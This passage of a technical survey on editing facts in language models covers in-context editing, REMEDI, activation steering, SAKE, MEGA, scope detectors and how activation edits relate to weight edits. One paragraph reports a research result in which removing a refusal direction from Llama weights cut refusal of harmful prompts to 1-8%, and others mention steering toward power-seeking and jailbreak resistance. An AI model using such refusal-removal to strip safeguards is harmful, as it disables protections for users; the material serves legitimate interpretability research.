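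Researchers are still working out which demonstrations to include in the prompt, and how many. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many unhelpful retain examples can make a model return to its old answer, and trains a retriever to choose how many demonstrations each question needs. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which this kind of retriever filtered out every retain example and the model then answered an unrelated question incorrectly.

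IKE's measured locality depends on the test. *The Anatomy of an Edit* used 16 demonstrations and measured how often answers to unrelated CounterFact prompts stayed the same, which is stricter than checking whether the correct object is more probable than the new one. Only 17% of answers stayed the same in GPT-2 XL and 34% in LLaMA2-7B. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) measured a locality of 64% for IKE with Llama-2-7B on zsRE, where the unrelated questions are easier to tell apart from the edited one.

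The old answer remains more available after IKE than after ROME. Zheng and colleagues found that ROME cut the old answer's probability by more than half for 99.3% of facts, while IKE did so for 50.5%. Keeping the old answer available is useful when a fact has gone out of date, because a user may still ask who was president in 2017, but it is a drawback when the model must no longer give that answer.

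### Building a hidden state from a description

When a prompt states a new fact, the model converts the text into hidden states. Representation patching instead replaces a hidden state directly with another one. In causal tracing, the replacement comes from a different run of the model, while REMEDI, a method from Hernandez and colleagues, builds it from a written description.

To place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, REMEDI first runs the model on a sentence that states the new fact and averages the hidden states over the words "is located in Rome". Call this average $h_{attr}$, for attribute. The model's ordinary hidden state at "Tower" is $h_{entity}$. REMEDI replaces it with

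$$z = h_{entity} + W h_{attr} + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are part of the editor, not the language model. They are needed because the model may not encode "located in Rome" in the same form when it represents the phrase "is located in Rome" as when it represents a tower that is there.

Hernandez and colleagues learned $W$ and $b$ from 5,000 examples while keeping the language model fixed. Each example has a prompt, an entity, an attribute and a continuation that should become likely. They minimize

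$$-\log P_z(o^*) \;+\; \lambda_1 \log P_z(o) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

where $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. The first term makes the new object more probable and the second makes the old one less so. The sum runs over the words between the entity and the answer, and penalizes any change in the model's predictions there. Without it, the editor could succeed by making the model say "Rome" everywhere. The objective resembles the one ROME uses to find its value vector, but ROME has to solve its version again for every fact. REMEDI's map, once trained, handles facts that were not among its examples, and each new edit costs one short run over the description.

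In the occupation test, REMEDI improved GPT-J's answers with a vector built from the biographical sentence already in the prompt. The edit therefore strengthened the model's representation of something it had already processed, without adding new information.

Hernandez and colleagues also tried to overwrite background knowledge, using 5,000 CounterFact edits that REMEDI had not been trained on. On reworded prompts, the new object was more probable than the old one 98.2% of the time with REMEDI, 80.2% with the new fact in the prompt, and 100% with ROME. The 80.2% is lower than the 91.0% that Zheng and colleagues measured for paraphrases on the same model, so the wording of the prompts evidently matters.

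On questions about neighbouring subjects, REMEDI scored 100%, against ROME's 79.1%. Putting the new fact in the prompt also scored 100%, though it scored only 37.9% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. The difference must be that Hernandez and colleagues made the change only when a prompt was about the edited entity. Their result therefore shows what happens when someone always knows which questions an edit concerns, as the experimenters did.

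The edits changed more about an entity than the intended fact. Hernandez and colleagues measured this by comparing the text that GPT-J wrote after openings such as "Leonhard Euler is" before and after each edit. The similarity score was 24.8 for REMEDI, 27.0 for ROME and 40.5 when the new fact was put in the prompt instead. After an edit changed Euler's field to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. This could be a sensible revision, since opera composers are more often Italian than Swiss, or it could be damage to the model's other knowledge of Euler.

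REMEDI's vectors can also help read hidden states. If $h_{entity}$ points more strongly along the vector for "is located in London" than along the one for "is located in Arizona", the model should place the bridge in London. Hernandez and colleagues used this to predict when GPT-J would contradict its prompt. The correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.24, higher than for the other probes they tried but far below the 0.93 of a classifier trained directly on the model's errors.

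### Adding the difference between two prompts

Activation addition needs no training. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the hidden states that enter a chosen layer. They subtract one set from the other and add the result, multiplied by a coefficient $c$, to the hidden states for the user's prompt:

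$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Everything the two prompts have in common should cancel, leaving mostly the difference in meaning. The method pads the shorter prompt with spaces so that the tokens line up, then adds the differences starting at the first token of the user's prompt.

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Ostermann and colleagues argue that it needs only the weaker assumption that these directions are approximately stable across enough inputs.

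In one example, Turner and colleagues subtracted the hidden states for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and added ten times the difference at layer 24 of GPT-2 XL. They then prompted the model for where people flock to see the tower. The completion gave the Vatican instead of Paris, but went on to describe the dome of St. Peter's and a building that has been called "the most beautiful church in the world". The vector seems to have changed the topic to Rome rather than changed the tower's location. The researchers tuned the layer and the coefficient by hand, and this was the best of three completions, so the example shows that a contrast vector can change a factual answer but doesn't establish how often this happens.

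The paper's systematic tests cover topics and sentiment. With a "weddings" vector added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2 XL's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. Turner and colleagues also tested whether adding the vector has the same effect as adding the word "weddings" to the prompt. On sentences about weddings, the vector lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 12.5%, and the word lowered it by 11.0%. On other sentences, the word raised perplexity by 13.2%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. Adding the vector was therefore not equivalent to adding the word to the prompt, at least in this case.

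For facts, the main weakness is that the method adds the same vector for every prompt and cannot adapt it to the question. If the edit is meant to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should answer "Rome" to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Italy" to "Which country is it in?", but its answer to "Where is the Louvre?" should not change.

### Fitting a map to one fact

*SAKE* (Steering Activations for Knowledge Editing; Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed vector with a map that depends on the hidden state. It first treats a fact as a large collection of prompts rather than a single sentence. An expert, or a language model such as GPT-4, writes paraphrases of the edited question and prompts about the edit's consequences, such as "The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is". Each prompt stops just before the answer.

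They then run the unedited model on every prompt twice.

1. For the source states, they give the model the plain prompt and record the last layer's hidden state at the last token. From this state the model would go on to say "Paris" or "France".
2. For the target states, they put an instruction in front that makes the model give the new answer, for example "Do not mention Paris. Repeat this sentence: The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome." They repeat the plain prompt after it and record the hidden state at the same place.

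SAKE gets its target states by prompting the model with an instruction, then learns to reproduce that effect when the instruction is absent. If the instructed model gets a consequence wrong, the map will learn the wrong target.

The map has the form $m(h) = Ah + b$. Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ be the averages of the source and target states, and $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ their covariance matrices, which describe how widely and in which directions the states spread. Let $S$ be the square root of $\Sigma_s$, the matrix that gives $\Sigma_s$ when multiplied by itself. Then

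$$A = S^{-1}\sqrt{S\,\Sigma_t\,S}\;S^{-1}, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

The formula comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least overall movement. If both sets of states follow normal distributions, this map turns the first into the second in that way.

With a single coordinate, the formula reduces to

$$m(h) = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}(h - \mu_s)$$

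If the source states average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target states average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, a state of 2 moves to 10, a shift of 8, and a state of 3 moves to 13, a shift of 10. Because the shift depends on the starting state, the map may be able to turn "Paris" into "Rome" for one prompt and "France" into "Italy" for another. When the source and target states have the same spread, $A$ is the identity matrix and SAKE adds the fixed vector $\mu_t - \mu_s$, much as activation addition does.

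Because SAKE works on the last layer, the model converts the altered state directly into probabilities for the next token. SAKE leaves the model's representation of the Eiffel Tower as it was and changes only how the finished result turns into a word. Any further text follows from "Rome" now being part of what the model has written.

### Where the new answer takes effect

*The Anatomy of an Edit* asks whether the last layer is the right place for this. Its answer comes from a comparison of four editing methods, namely fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and IKE, on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. For each attention or feed-forward block, the paper measures how much the block's output $c_l$ raises the log-probability of a token $y$ when added to the residual stream $h$:

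$$C_l(y) = \log P(y \mid h + c_l) - \log P(y \mid h)$$

The paper gets these probabilities by decoding the residual stream at that point as if the model had no further layers. For example, a block that raises "Rome" from 5% to 20% contributes $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The paper computes this contribution for the new and old answers before and after each edit, then averages the changes over roughly 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

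Successful edits followed a similar pattern with all four methods. Attention blocks in the middle and late layers promoted the new answer most, while attention and feed-forward blocks in the middle layers together suppressed the old one. The feed-forward blocks did little to promote the new answer in GPT-2 XL and contributed modestly in LLaMA2-7B.

A prompt changes no weights and ROME rewrites a feed-forward matrix, yet both lead to the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that both use a mechanism the model already had, in which attention carries information about the subject to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues had proposed this mechanism for unedited facts.

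The method of measurement may explain part of the similarity. The paper reports scores at the last token of the prompt. ROME changes a feed-forward output at the subject's last token, usually several words earlier, and only attention can move information from one token to another. So attention would have to carry "Rome" to the last token even if the decisive change happened in a feed-forward block. The setup does not similarly account for the finding that both kinds of block suppress the old answer. The scores are also observational, since nobody disabled the blocks to see whether the edit then failed. The study covers two older models, each with one edit at a time, so it cannot show whether the pattern holds in newer models or after hundreds of edits.

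The paper uses these results to design MEGA (mechanism-guided activation steering). MEGA keeps SAKE's source and target states, its type of map and its scope detector, but intervenes at a different point. At each layer in a chosen range, it changes the attention block's output so that the residual stream just after attention matches the mapped state. The feed-forward block then processes the result as usual. On CounterFact, the range is layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers (numbered from 0) and 13 to 31 of LLaMA2-7B's 32.

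MEGA also compresses the states before it fits the map. A hidden state in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates, and one of the paper's datasets has about 110 prompts per edit, far too few to estimate how 1,600 coordinates vary together. MEGA therefore uses principal component analysis to keep only the 512 directions in which the recorded states vary most. The paper reports that this made the maps more stable than fitting them in the full space.

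Some of the paper's tests on GPT-2 XL support steering attention outputs rather than feed-forward outputs. With 120 CounterFact edits, steering the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer 98% of the time, compared with 3% for the feed-forward outputs in the same layers. MEGA worked poorly in early layers, succeeding on 22% of edits when it used layers 0 to 25.

The tests give less support to the exact range. MEGA succeeded about as often in layers 31 to 47 (100%) as in layers 15 to 40 (99%), even though steering the attention outputs alone in the later range worked only 23% of the time. A change to the residual stream near the end of the model goes almost directly to the output, so it can succeed whether or not those layers normally produce the answer. Wang and Veitch's warning about inferring a location from a successful edit applies here.

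### What has to run with the model

ROME changes a model's weights, so anyone who loads the edited model also gets the edit. The methods in this section leave the weights unchanged, so they have to be applied each time the model answers a question.

| Method | Prepared beforehand | Needed for each question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | One sentence | A slightly longer prompt |
| IKE | The fact and up to 32 demonstrations | A much longer prompt |
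| REMEDI | A trained map for the model and a vector for the new attribute | Code that finds the entity's token and replaces its hidden state in one layer |
| Activation addition | Two short runs | Code that adds the difference in one layer |
| SAKE | Prompts, a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ for each fact | A scope detector, and code that maps the last hidden state |
| MEGA | Prompts and a map for each fact at each of 17 to 26 layers | A scope detector, and code that intervenes at each of those layers |

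The two prompting methods work with any model that accepts text, including one offered only as an online service. The others need access to hidden states, which Turner and colleagues note such services generally do not provide. Storage can also add up, since SAKE's matrix $A$ for GPT-2 XL has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or 2.56 million numbers, for each edited fact. Because each fact has its own map, an operator can delete one without changing the others.

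SAKE's scope detector is a simple distance test. It turns the user's prompt into a vector $e$, measures how far this lies from the average $\bar{e}$ of the prompts written for the edit, and applies the map only if

$$\|e - \bar{e}\| < \varepsilon$$

The results depend heavily on the threshold $\varepsilon$. When Scialanga and colleagues varied it for 150 CounterFact edits, a larger threshold reached more paraphrases but also changed more unrelated answers, as expected. No single value suits all questions. MEGA uses 6.5 for CounterFact and 5.0 for a set of edits from RippleEdits, and neither value may suit the questions of real users, which don't come from a dataset.

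When the detector misses a relevant question, the model runs as though nobody had edited it and answers "Paris". A user could read that the tower is in Rome, rephrase the question, and then read that it is in Paris. When the detector accepts an irrelevant question, the code applies a map to a hidden state unlike those the map was fitted to. Scialanga and colleagues call the results unpredictable, and the model may give a wrong answer other than "Rome".

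The detector can affect locality more than the edit it controls does. On LLaMA2-7B, *The Anatomy of an Edit* tested eight versions of its method that used different blocks and layers but the same detector. All eight left 88.8% of unrelated answers unchanged, including two feed-forward versions that almost never produced the new answer. This is probably because the detector wrongly accepted about 11% of the unrelated prompts and every version then changed the answers to those prompts.

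A trained classifier can replace the distance test. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B), and adds a steering vector only where the classifier detects a match. The paper addresses questions that are related to an edit but have a different answer. If an edit moves the basketball player Luka Doncic to the Lakers, the answer to "Who does Luka Doncic play with?" should be the names of his new teammates, but an edited model may answer "Lakers". A classifier that only switches the edit on or off cannot prevent this error, because the edit changes the answer to this question and so should be on. The steering itself has to lead to the right names.

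In-context editing avoids the need to judge which edits are relevant only while there are few facts to state. A prompt has limited room, so Zheng and colleagues suggest storing edits externally and retrieving the relevant one for each question, which brings that need back. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) applies this approach to models that process images as well as text, with a routing step to determine whether the retrieved edit should apply.

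Each added edit is another chance for a false match. If every detector wrongly accepted one unrelated question in a thousand, and the mistakes were independent, then with 1,000 edits in place about 63% of unrelated questions would trigger at least one of them. Real systems can reduce this problem by applying only the closest match, but MEGA's results come from one edit at a time, so they don't show how well that would work.

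## Are an activation edit and a weight edit the same operation?

Engineers can turn some activation edits into exactly equivalent weight changes, so they no longer need to run extra code alongside the model. For other activation edits, a given weight change is equivalent for only one input at a time.

The opposite conversion is always possible. A matrix $W$ turns its input $k$ into $Wk$, and after a weight edit it returns

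$$(W + \Delta W)k = Wk + \Delta W k$$

Outside code could leave $W$ alone, read $k$, and add the vector $\Delta W k$ to the output. The model would then give the same answers as the edited one, whatever the input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, build a general account on this observation. They describe fine-tuning, LoRA (a cheaper form of fine-tuning in which $\Delta W$ is the product of two thin matrices) and steering as different ways to produce a shift

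$$\Delta h = \Delta W k + \Delta b$$

Here $b$ is a bias, a vector of learned numbers that some layers add to their output. ROME uses only the first term, so its shift depends on the input, while a steering vector uses only the second term.

### A constant vector and the bias

If a layer computes $Wk + b$ and outside code adds a vector $v$ to the result, the output is

$$Wk + b + v = Wk + (b + v)$$

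An engineer can therefore store $b + v$ in the model file instead of $b$ and delete the code that adds $v$. Xu and colleagues accordingly treat steering as a change to a bias. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict them in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, where they write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights".

Glass and colleagues consider a layer that consists only of a matrix, while Xu and colleagues assume that it also has a bias. A matrix alone always returns zero when its input is zero, so no change to it can add the same nonzero vector to every output. GPT-2 and GPT-J have a bias at the end of each feed-forward block, although the formulas given earlier leave it out. Gemma and Llama have no such bias, as Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. Xu and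 colleagues ran some of their experiments on a Gemma model, which would need an added bias to hold the steering vector. Adding one is easy, but the software that loads the model must then support it.

A bias also acts at every token, so changing one would not exactly reproduce REMEDI or activation addition as Turner and colleagues use it. REMEDI changes the hidden state only at the token that names the entity, and activation addition changes it at only as many tokens as the contrasting prompts contain.

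### Removing a direction from every layer

Some steering methods remove something from the hidden states instead of adding to them. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1 that represents a concept or behaviour, such as refusing a request. The number $d^T h$ measures how far the hidden state $h$ extends along $d$, and subtracting that part gives

$$h' = h - d\,(d^T h) = (I - dd^T)\,h$$

Engineers can fold this edit into the weights even when the model has no biases. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, and each contribution is a matrix times some vector:

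$$h = \sum_j W_j z_j$$

The matrices $W_j$ are the ones that write to the residual stream, which Glass and colleagues list as the token embedding (which supplies each token's first vector), the output matrix of each attention block and the last matrix of each feed-forward block. Removing $d$ from the sum is the same as removing it from every term:

$$h' = \sum_j (I - dd^T)\,W_j z_j = \sum_j (W_j - dd^T W_j)\,z_j$$

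Each matrix that writes to the stream therefore becomes

$$W' = W - dd^T W$$

If the layers have biases, each bias must be edited the same way. No block can then write anything along $d$, so the stream never contains it. The result matches an activation edit that removes $d$ after every block, but not one that removes $d$ at a single layer, because changing the earlier matrices also changes the earlier layers' inputs.

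Glass and colleagues used this formula to stop three Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, from refusing harmful requests. On 100 harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 96–98% to 1–8%, with no extra code running alongside the models. Multiplying $dd^T W$ by a number between 0 and 1 makes the removal partial, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the behaviour. Strengthening only scales what is already in the hidden state, so it cannot introduce a missing concept, whereas adding a constant vector can.

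This limits the method's use for editing facts. Removing a "Paris" direction would not replace it with Rome, and it would affect facts about the Louvre as much as facts about the Eiffel Tower.

### One shift applied in two ways

The two-dimensional example that illustrated ROME also shows how steering and weight editing differ. In that example, $W$ was the identity matrix, and the edit had to send the key $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$, a shift of $r = (-1, 2)$. ROME's rank-one edit adds $r$ scaled by the match between the input and the edited key, while a steering vector adds all of $r$ whatever the input. The last column of the table shows the result of adding $r$ only if a scope detector finds the input key within 0.7 of $(1,0)$.

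| Key | Unedited output | Rank-one edit | Constant vector | Constant vector with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1), at a right angle to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), overlapping with it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | (−0.2, 2.6) | (−0.2, 2.6) |

All three edits give the same result for the edited key, so testing only the edited question would not distinguish them. The constant vector also changes the output for the unrelated key $(0,1)$. If that key belonged to the Louvre, steering would shift the output for the museum towards Rome as strongly as it shifts the output for the tower.

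The detector restores selectivity, but unlike the rank-one edit, it applies either the whole shift or none of it. The overlapping key, which gets 80% of the shift from the rank-one edit, gets 100% with a detector threshold of 0.7 and nothing with a threshold of 0.6. A detector can also use more information than the rank-one edit, which responds only to the key at one token in one layer. SAKE's detector compares a vector for the whole prompt, so it may be able to separate two questions whose keys overlap.

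*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight edit that resembles a steering vector with a built-in switch. Each coordinate of a key is the activation of one neuron, and each column of $W_{proj}$ is the vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. Adding $r$ to one column therefore adds $r$ to the stream only when that neuron is active. The rank-one edit in the example added $r$ to the first of two columns. In a real model, ROME's update spreads over many columns, so a pattern of neurons acts as the switch.

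These differences can disappear in averages. Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors, LoRA updates and ordinary weight updates to promote concepts or traits such as power-seeking in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then varied the strength of each. All three produced similarly shaped curves. The model's preference for the target first rose in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while its text was most coherent and relevant near zero strength and became less so further from zero. The methods plausibly share a trade-off, but the curves don't show that the edits affect the model's response to any individual prompt in the same way.

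### Steering after a block

The hidden state leaving a block contains the block's own output and everything earlier layers added. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that steering and weight updates affect these two parts differently.

The feed-forward block in most current models has two matrices that read the input and one that writes the output. To a first approximation, a small change to the block's input can have the same kinds of effect as small changes to the two reading matrices. Its effect lacks the term $\Delta W_{proj}\,k$, which comes from changing the writing matrix. ROME edits this matrix, so an activation edit that imitates ROME should act after the feed-forward block rather than before it.

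The remaining choice is whether to steer the feed-forward output on its own or the sum of that output and the residual stream. Adila and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes what attention has written. Let $x$ be what enters the block from the residual stream and $F(x)$ the intermediate vector inside it, so that the unedited model computes $x + WF(x)$. If $F$ stays fixed, the two kinds of edit give

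$$\text{weight update:}\quad x + (W + \Delta W)\,F(x)$$

$$\text{steering:}\quad (I + S)\,\big(x + W F(x)\big)$$

Steering here means applying a learned linear map, in which the matrix $S$ determines the change, rather than adding a fixed vector. The weight update cannot change $x$, which passes through as before. Steering must apply the same map to both $x$ and the block's output.

An example with single numbers, adapted from the paper, illustrates this. Let $W = 1$, and let $F(x)$ equal $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The unedited model turns 1 into 2 and −1 into −1. Suppose the edit should keep the first result and change the second to −3.

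- A weight update cannot do this, because $F(-1) = 0$ and any multiple of zero is still zero.
- Steering can multiply −1 by 3 to get −3, but it then also turns 2 into 6.
- Both together succeed. If the weight update changes $W$ from 1 to −1/3, the sums become 2/3 and −1, and steering multiplies them by 3 to give 2 and −3.

In a real model, $x$ and the block's output have thousands of coordinates and may lie in different directions, so steering can sometimes separate them. Adila and colleagues note that this can require a map with very large entries.

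Steering can nevertheless come close to fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues report that steering after each block came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. Training activation and weight changes together barely helped at first, because they learned much the same thing. With a constraint that kept the two from overlapping, the combination beat either one alone by up to 3.8%. These results are for learning whole tasks, where a method can match fine-tuning's average accuracy without producing the same output on every input.

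For an edited fact, the distinction affects what happens to the old answer. If earlier layers have already written "Paris" into the residual stream, a weight edit in a later block has to add something that outweighs it. A map applied after the block can shrink "Paris" directly, but it also shrinks anything else in the same direction.

### Using a steering vector to choose weight edits

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) convert steering vectors into weight edits without trying to make the two equivalent. They consider it a weakness that a steering vector affects all tokens alike, and they use the vector mainly to identify which parts of the model to change.

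They first compute a steering vector $v$ for each attention and feed-forward block, by subtracting the block's average output over responses without the desired behaviour from its average over responses with it. They then treat each attention head and each feed-forward neuron as a separate component with its own small matrix $W_i$. Every component can receive a rank-one update

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, u_i k_i^T$$

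whose three parts they determine in turn.

1. The output direction $u_i$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, so that the edit changes the component's output only along the steering vector.
2. The input direction $k_i$ is $W_i^T v$ scaled to length 1. With this choice, the edit acts most strongly on the inputs for which the component already writes most strongly along $v$.
3. The strength $\lambda_i$ depends on a score $g_i$, the cosine of the angle between $v$ and the component's output for its average input. Components that usually write along $v$ get a positive $\lambda_i$, which strengthens them, and components that write against it get a negative one.

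The formula for the strength is

$$\lambda_i = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

where the researchers choose $\rho$ and $\alpha$. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a component needs a score above 0.16 in size to be edited at all. A score of 0.15 gives a strength of 0, a score of 0.18 gives 0.5, and a score of −0.2 gives −1.

The first two steps of Steer2Edit give the same directions as removing a direction $d$ from a matrix $W$, where the update $-dd^T W$ has $d$ as its column and a multiple of $d^T W$ as its row. However, Steer2Edit chooses the strength separately for each component and leaves most components unchanged when few of them matter.

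Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods on three behaviours, using two models for each. They measured usefulness as average accuracy on unrelated benchmarks, except for reasoning length, where they used accuracy on the reasoning tasks. The last column gives Steer2Edit's average advantage over the best steering method at the same level of usefulness.

| Behaviour | Models | Measure | Advantage |
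|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusals under two kinds of attack | 17.2% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3-8B | True answer more probable than a plausible false one | 9.8% |
| Shorter reasoning | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | Number of reasoning tokens | 12.2% |

The advantage was not uniform, since a method that adds one vector at one layer achieved a similar balance of safety and usefulness on Mistral. Tuning may also account for part of the difference. Sun and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and two values of $\rho$ (one for attention and one for feed-forward blocks) for each model and behaviour, starting from a grid of 125 combinations, whereas two of the three steering methods always acted at the same relative depth. The experiments tested three behaviours and no facts, so they don't show that a similar conversion would work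 for a fact about the Eiffel Tower.

### A prompt as a weight update

For a block in which attention feeds into a feed-forward network, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a weight change that has exactly the same effect as adding a new fact to the prompt.

Let $A(x)$ be the output of attention at a token $x$ when the new fact is absent, and $A(c, x)$ the output when the prompt includes it as context $c$. The first matrix of the feed-forward network, $W$, then receives $A(c,x)$ instead of $A(x)$. The following change makes up for the missing context:

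$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(c,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^T}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W A(c,x)$, which is what the network would have computed from the full prompt. The formula for $\Delta W$ is ROME's, with $A(x)$ as the key, $W A(c,x)$ as the value, and the identity in place of the matrix that protects other facts. This update changes the first matrix of the feed-forward block, whereas ROME changes the last.

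Earlier results of this kind assumed a simplified form of attention. Dherin and colleagues allow any kind, but their theorem has other conditions:

- The token $x$ is fixed, and it stays in the input when the context is removed. A different token generally needs a different $\Delta W$.
- $A(x)$ is not zero, since the formula divides by its length.
- $\Delta W$ makes the network's first matrix product match exactly. Many changes do this, and the formula gives the smallest, as measured by the sum of its squared entries.
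- The block has no residual connection. With one, the block's final bias must change as well, and a model with several layers needs a separate pair of changes in each.

The bias change has the same form as a steering vector, so Dherin and colleagues present steering vectors and rank-one edits as two aspects of one phenomenon, and suggest that both act on the mechanism a model uses to adapt to its prompt. The theorem shows that two computations give the same output, but that doesn't establish this interpretation. A model that reads a prompt performs only one of the two computations, which is why they call the weight change "implicit".

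They checked the result on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the layers' outputs agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result from the last token to every position and to a more realistic arrangement of layers, and found that each position needs its own change.

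Goldwaser and colleagues extended the result to models without biases. Gemma multiplies each coordinate of the feed-forward output by a learned scale factor, and the researchers change these factors to add the offset that a bias would have provided. Suppose a coordinate of the output is 2 before scaling and the offset should be 6. Raising the scale factor by 3 adds 6. For another token whose coordinate is −1, the same change adds −3. Changing the scale factors can therefore reproduce an offset for any single token, but generally not the same offset for all tokens.

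Goldwaser and colleagues tested their patch on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights, using a prompt that asked for a weather forecast for Mars. The patched model without the prompt produced nearly the same probabilities as the original model with it. But they had to compute new weights for every token, each time first running the original model on the full prompt to find out what the patch should achieve. The test confirms the mathematics but doesn't provide a way to store a prompt permanently.

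### From one input to all inputs

The two-dimensional example shows why a match on one input guarantees so little. Let $W$ again be the identity, and suppose that a prompt moves the attention output for one question from $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$, and for a second question from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$. The smallest change that handles the first question leaves the second at $(0,1)$. One matrix can handle both:

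$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

But matching the first two questions fixes every entry of the matrix. For a third question at $(0.8, 0.6)$, the matrix produces a shift of $(-0.2, 1.6)$, and if the prompt would have caused a different shift, no single matrix can match all three. A matrix with a thousand input coordinates can match the shifts for a thousand independent inputs. It can match more only if the required shifts are a linear function of the inputs.

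A fixed change can still be a useful approximation. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for up to 100 sample questions, then found the single matrix with the smallest total squared error, much as MEMIT does for many facts. As the number of samples grew, the patched model's error on 100 new questions approached its error on the samples. They tested only a single layer trained on linear regression, so the result is weak evidence about facts in a language model.

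The same reasoning determines which activation edits a fixed change to a model's matrices and biases can replace:

| Activation edit | Exact replacement for every input? |
|---|---|
| Constant vector at every token | Yes, if the layer has a bias or somebody adds one |
| Removing a direction after every block | Yes, by changing everything that writes to the residual stream |
| Vector at one chosen token, as in REMEDI | Not in general, because the layer would have to respond to that token alone |
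| Map with a scope detector, as in SAKE | Not in general, because the detector switches the shift on and off abruptly |
| New fact in the prompt | Not in general, because each token needs its own change |

When an activation edit and a weight edit are the same operation, they must score the same on reliability, generalization, portability and locality, apart from rounding errors. They can differ only in persistence and auditability, which depend on where the change is stored. Other pairs of edits may agree on the edited question but differ on a paraphrase or a question about the Louvre, and only testing those questions can show whether they do.

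## Does the edit reach paraphrases and consequences?

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should do so however a user words the question, and it should also say that the tower is in Italy. On the main test of such consequences in 2023, stating the new fact in the prompt (in-context editing) worked better than editing the weights. In a 2026 comparison, activation steering led on most measures and in-context editing ranked near the bottom. Where the edit acts explains only part of these results, because the tests also differed in their prompts, models and the amount of data each method received.

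### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the six criteria of RippleEdits with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
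| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Under the compositionality I criterion, the model has to recall something about Prince's new sibling, so the right answer differs from the one the edit specified. Under compositionality II, the question describes Prince without naming him, and the right answer is the new sibling.

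Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an editor that trains a second network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a more precise weight change. They compared these with a prompt that put "Imagine that" before the new fact and gave no demonstrations. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL answered 38% of each of the two kinds of compositional question correctly, compared with 35% and 39% after MEMIT and 17% and 14% after MEND. MEND did better on logical generalization, scoring 39% against 27% for ROME and 29% for MEMIT. All three often changed the model's answers about the subject's other facts, scoring between 34% and 39% on relation specificity even though the test used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

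The weight editors averaged between 38% and 66% across models and subsets of the benchmark. The "Imagine that" prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and by 29 points on the first LLaMA (7 billion). On randomly chosen facts, LLaMA averaged 82.5% with the prompt and 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3, whose weights were not available to edit, averaged between 78% and 90% with the prompt.

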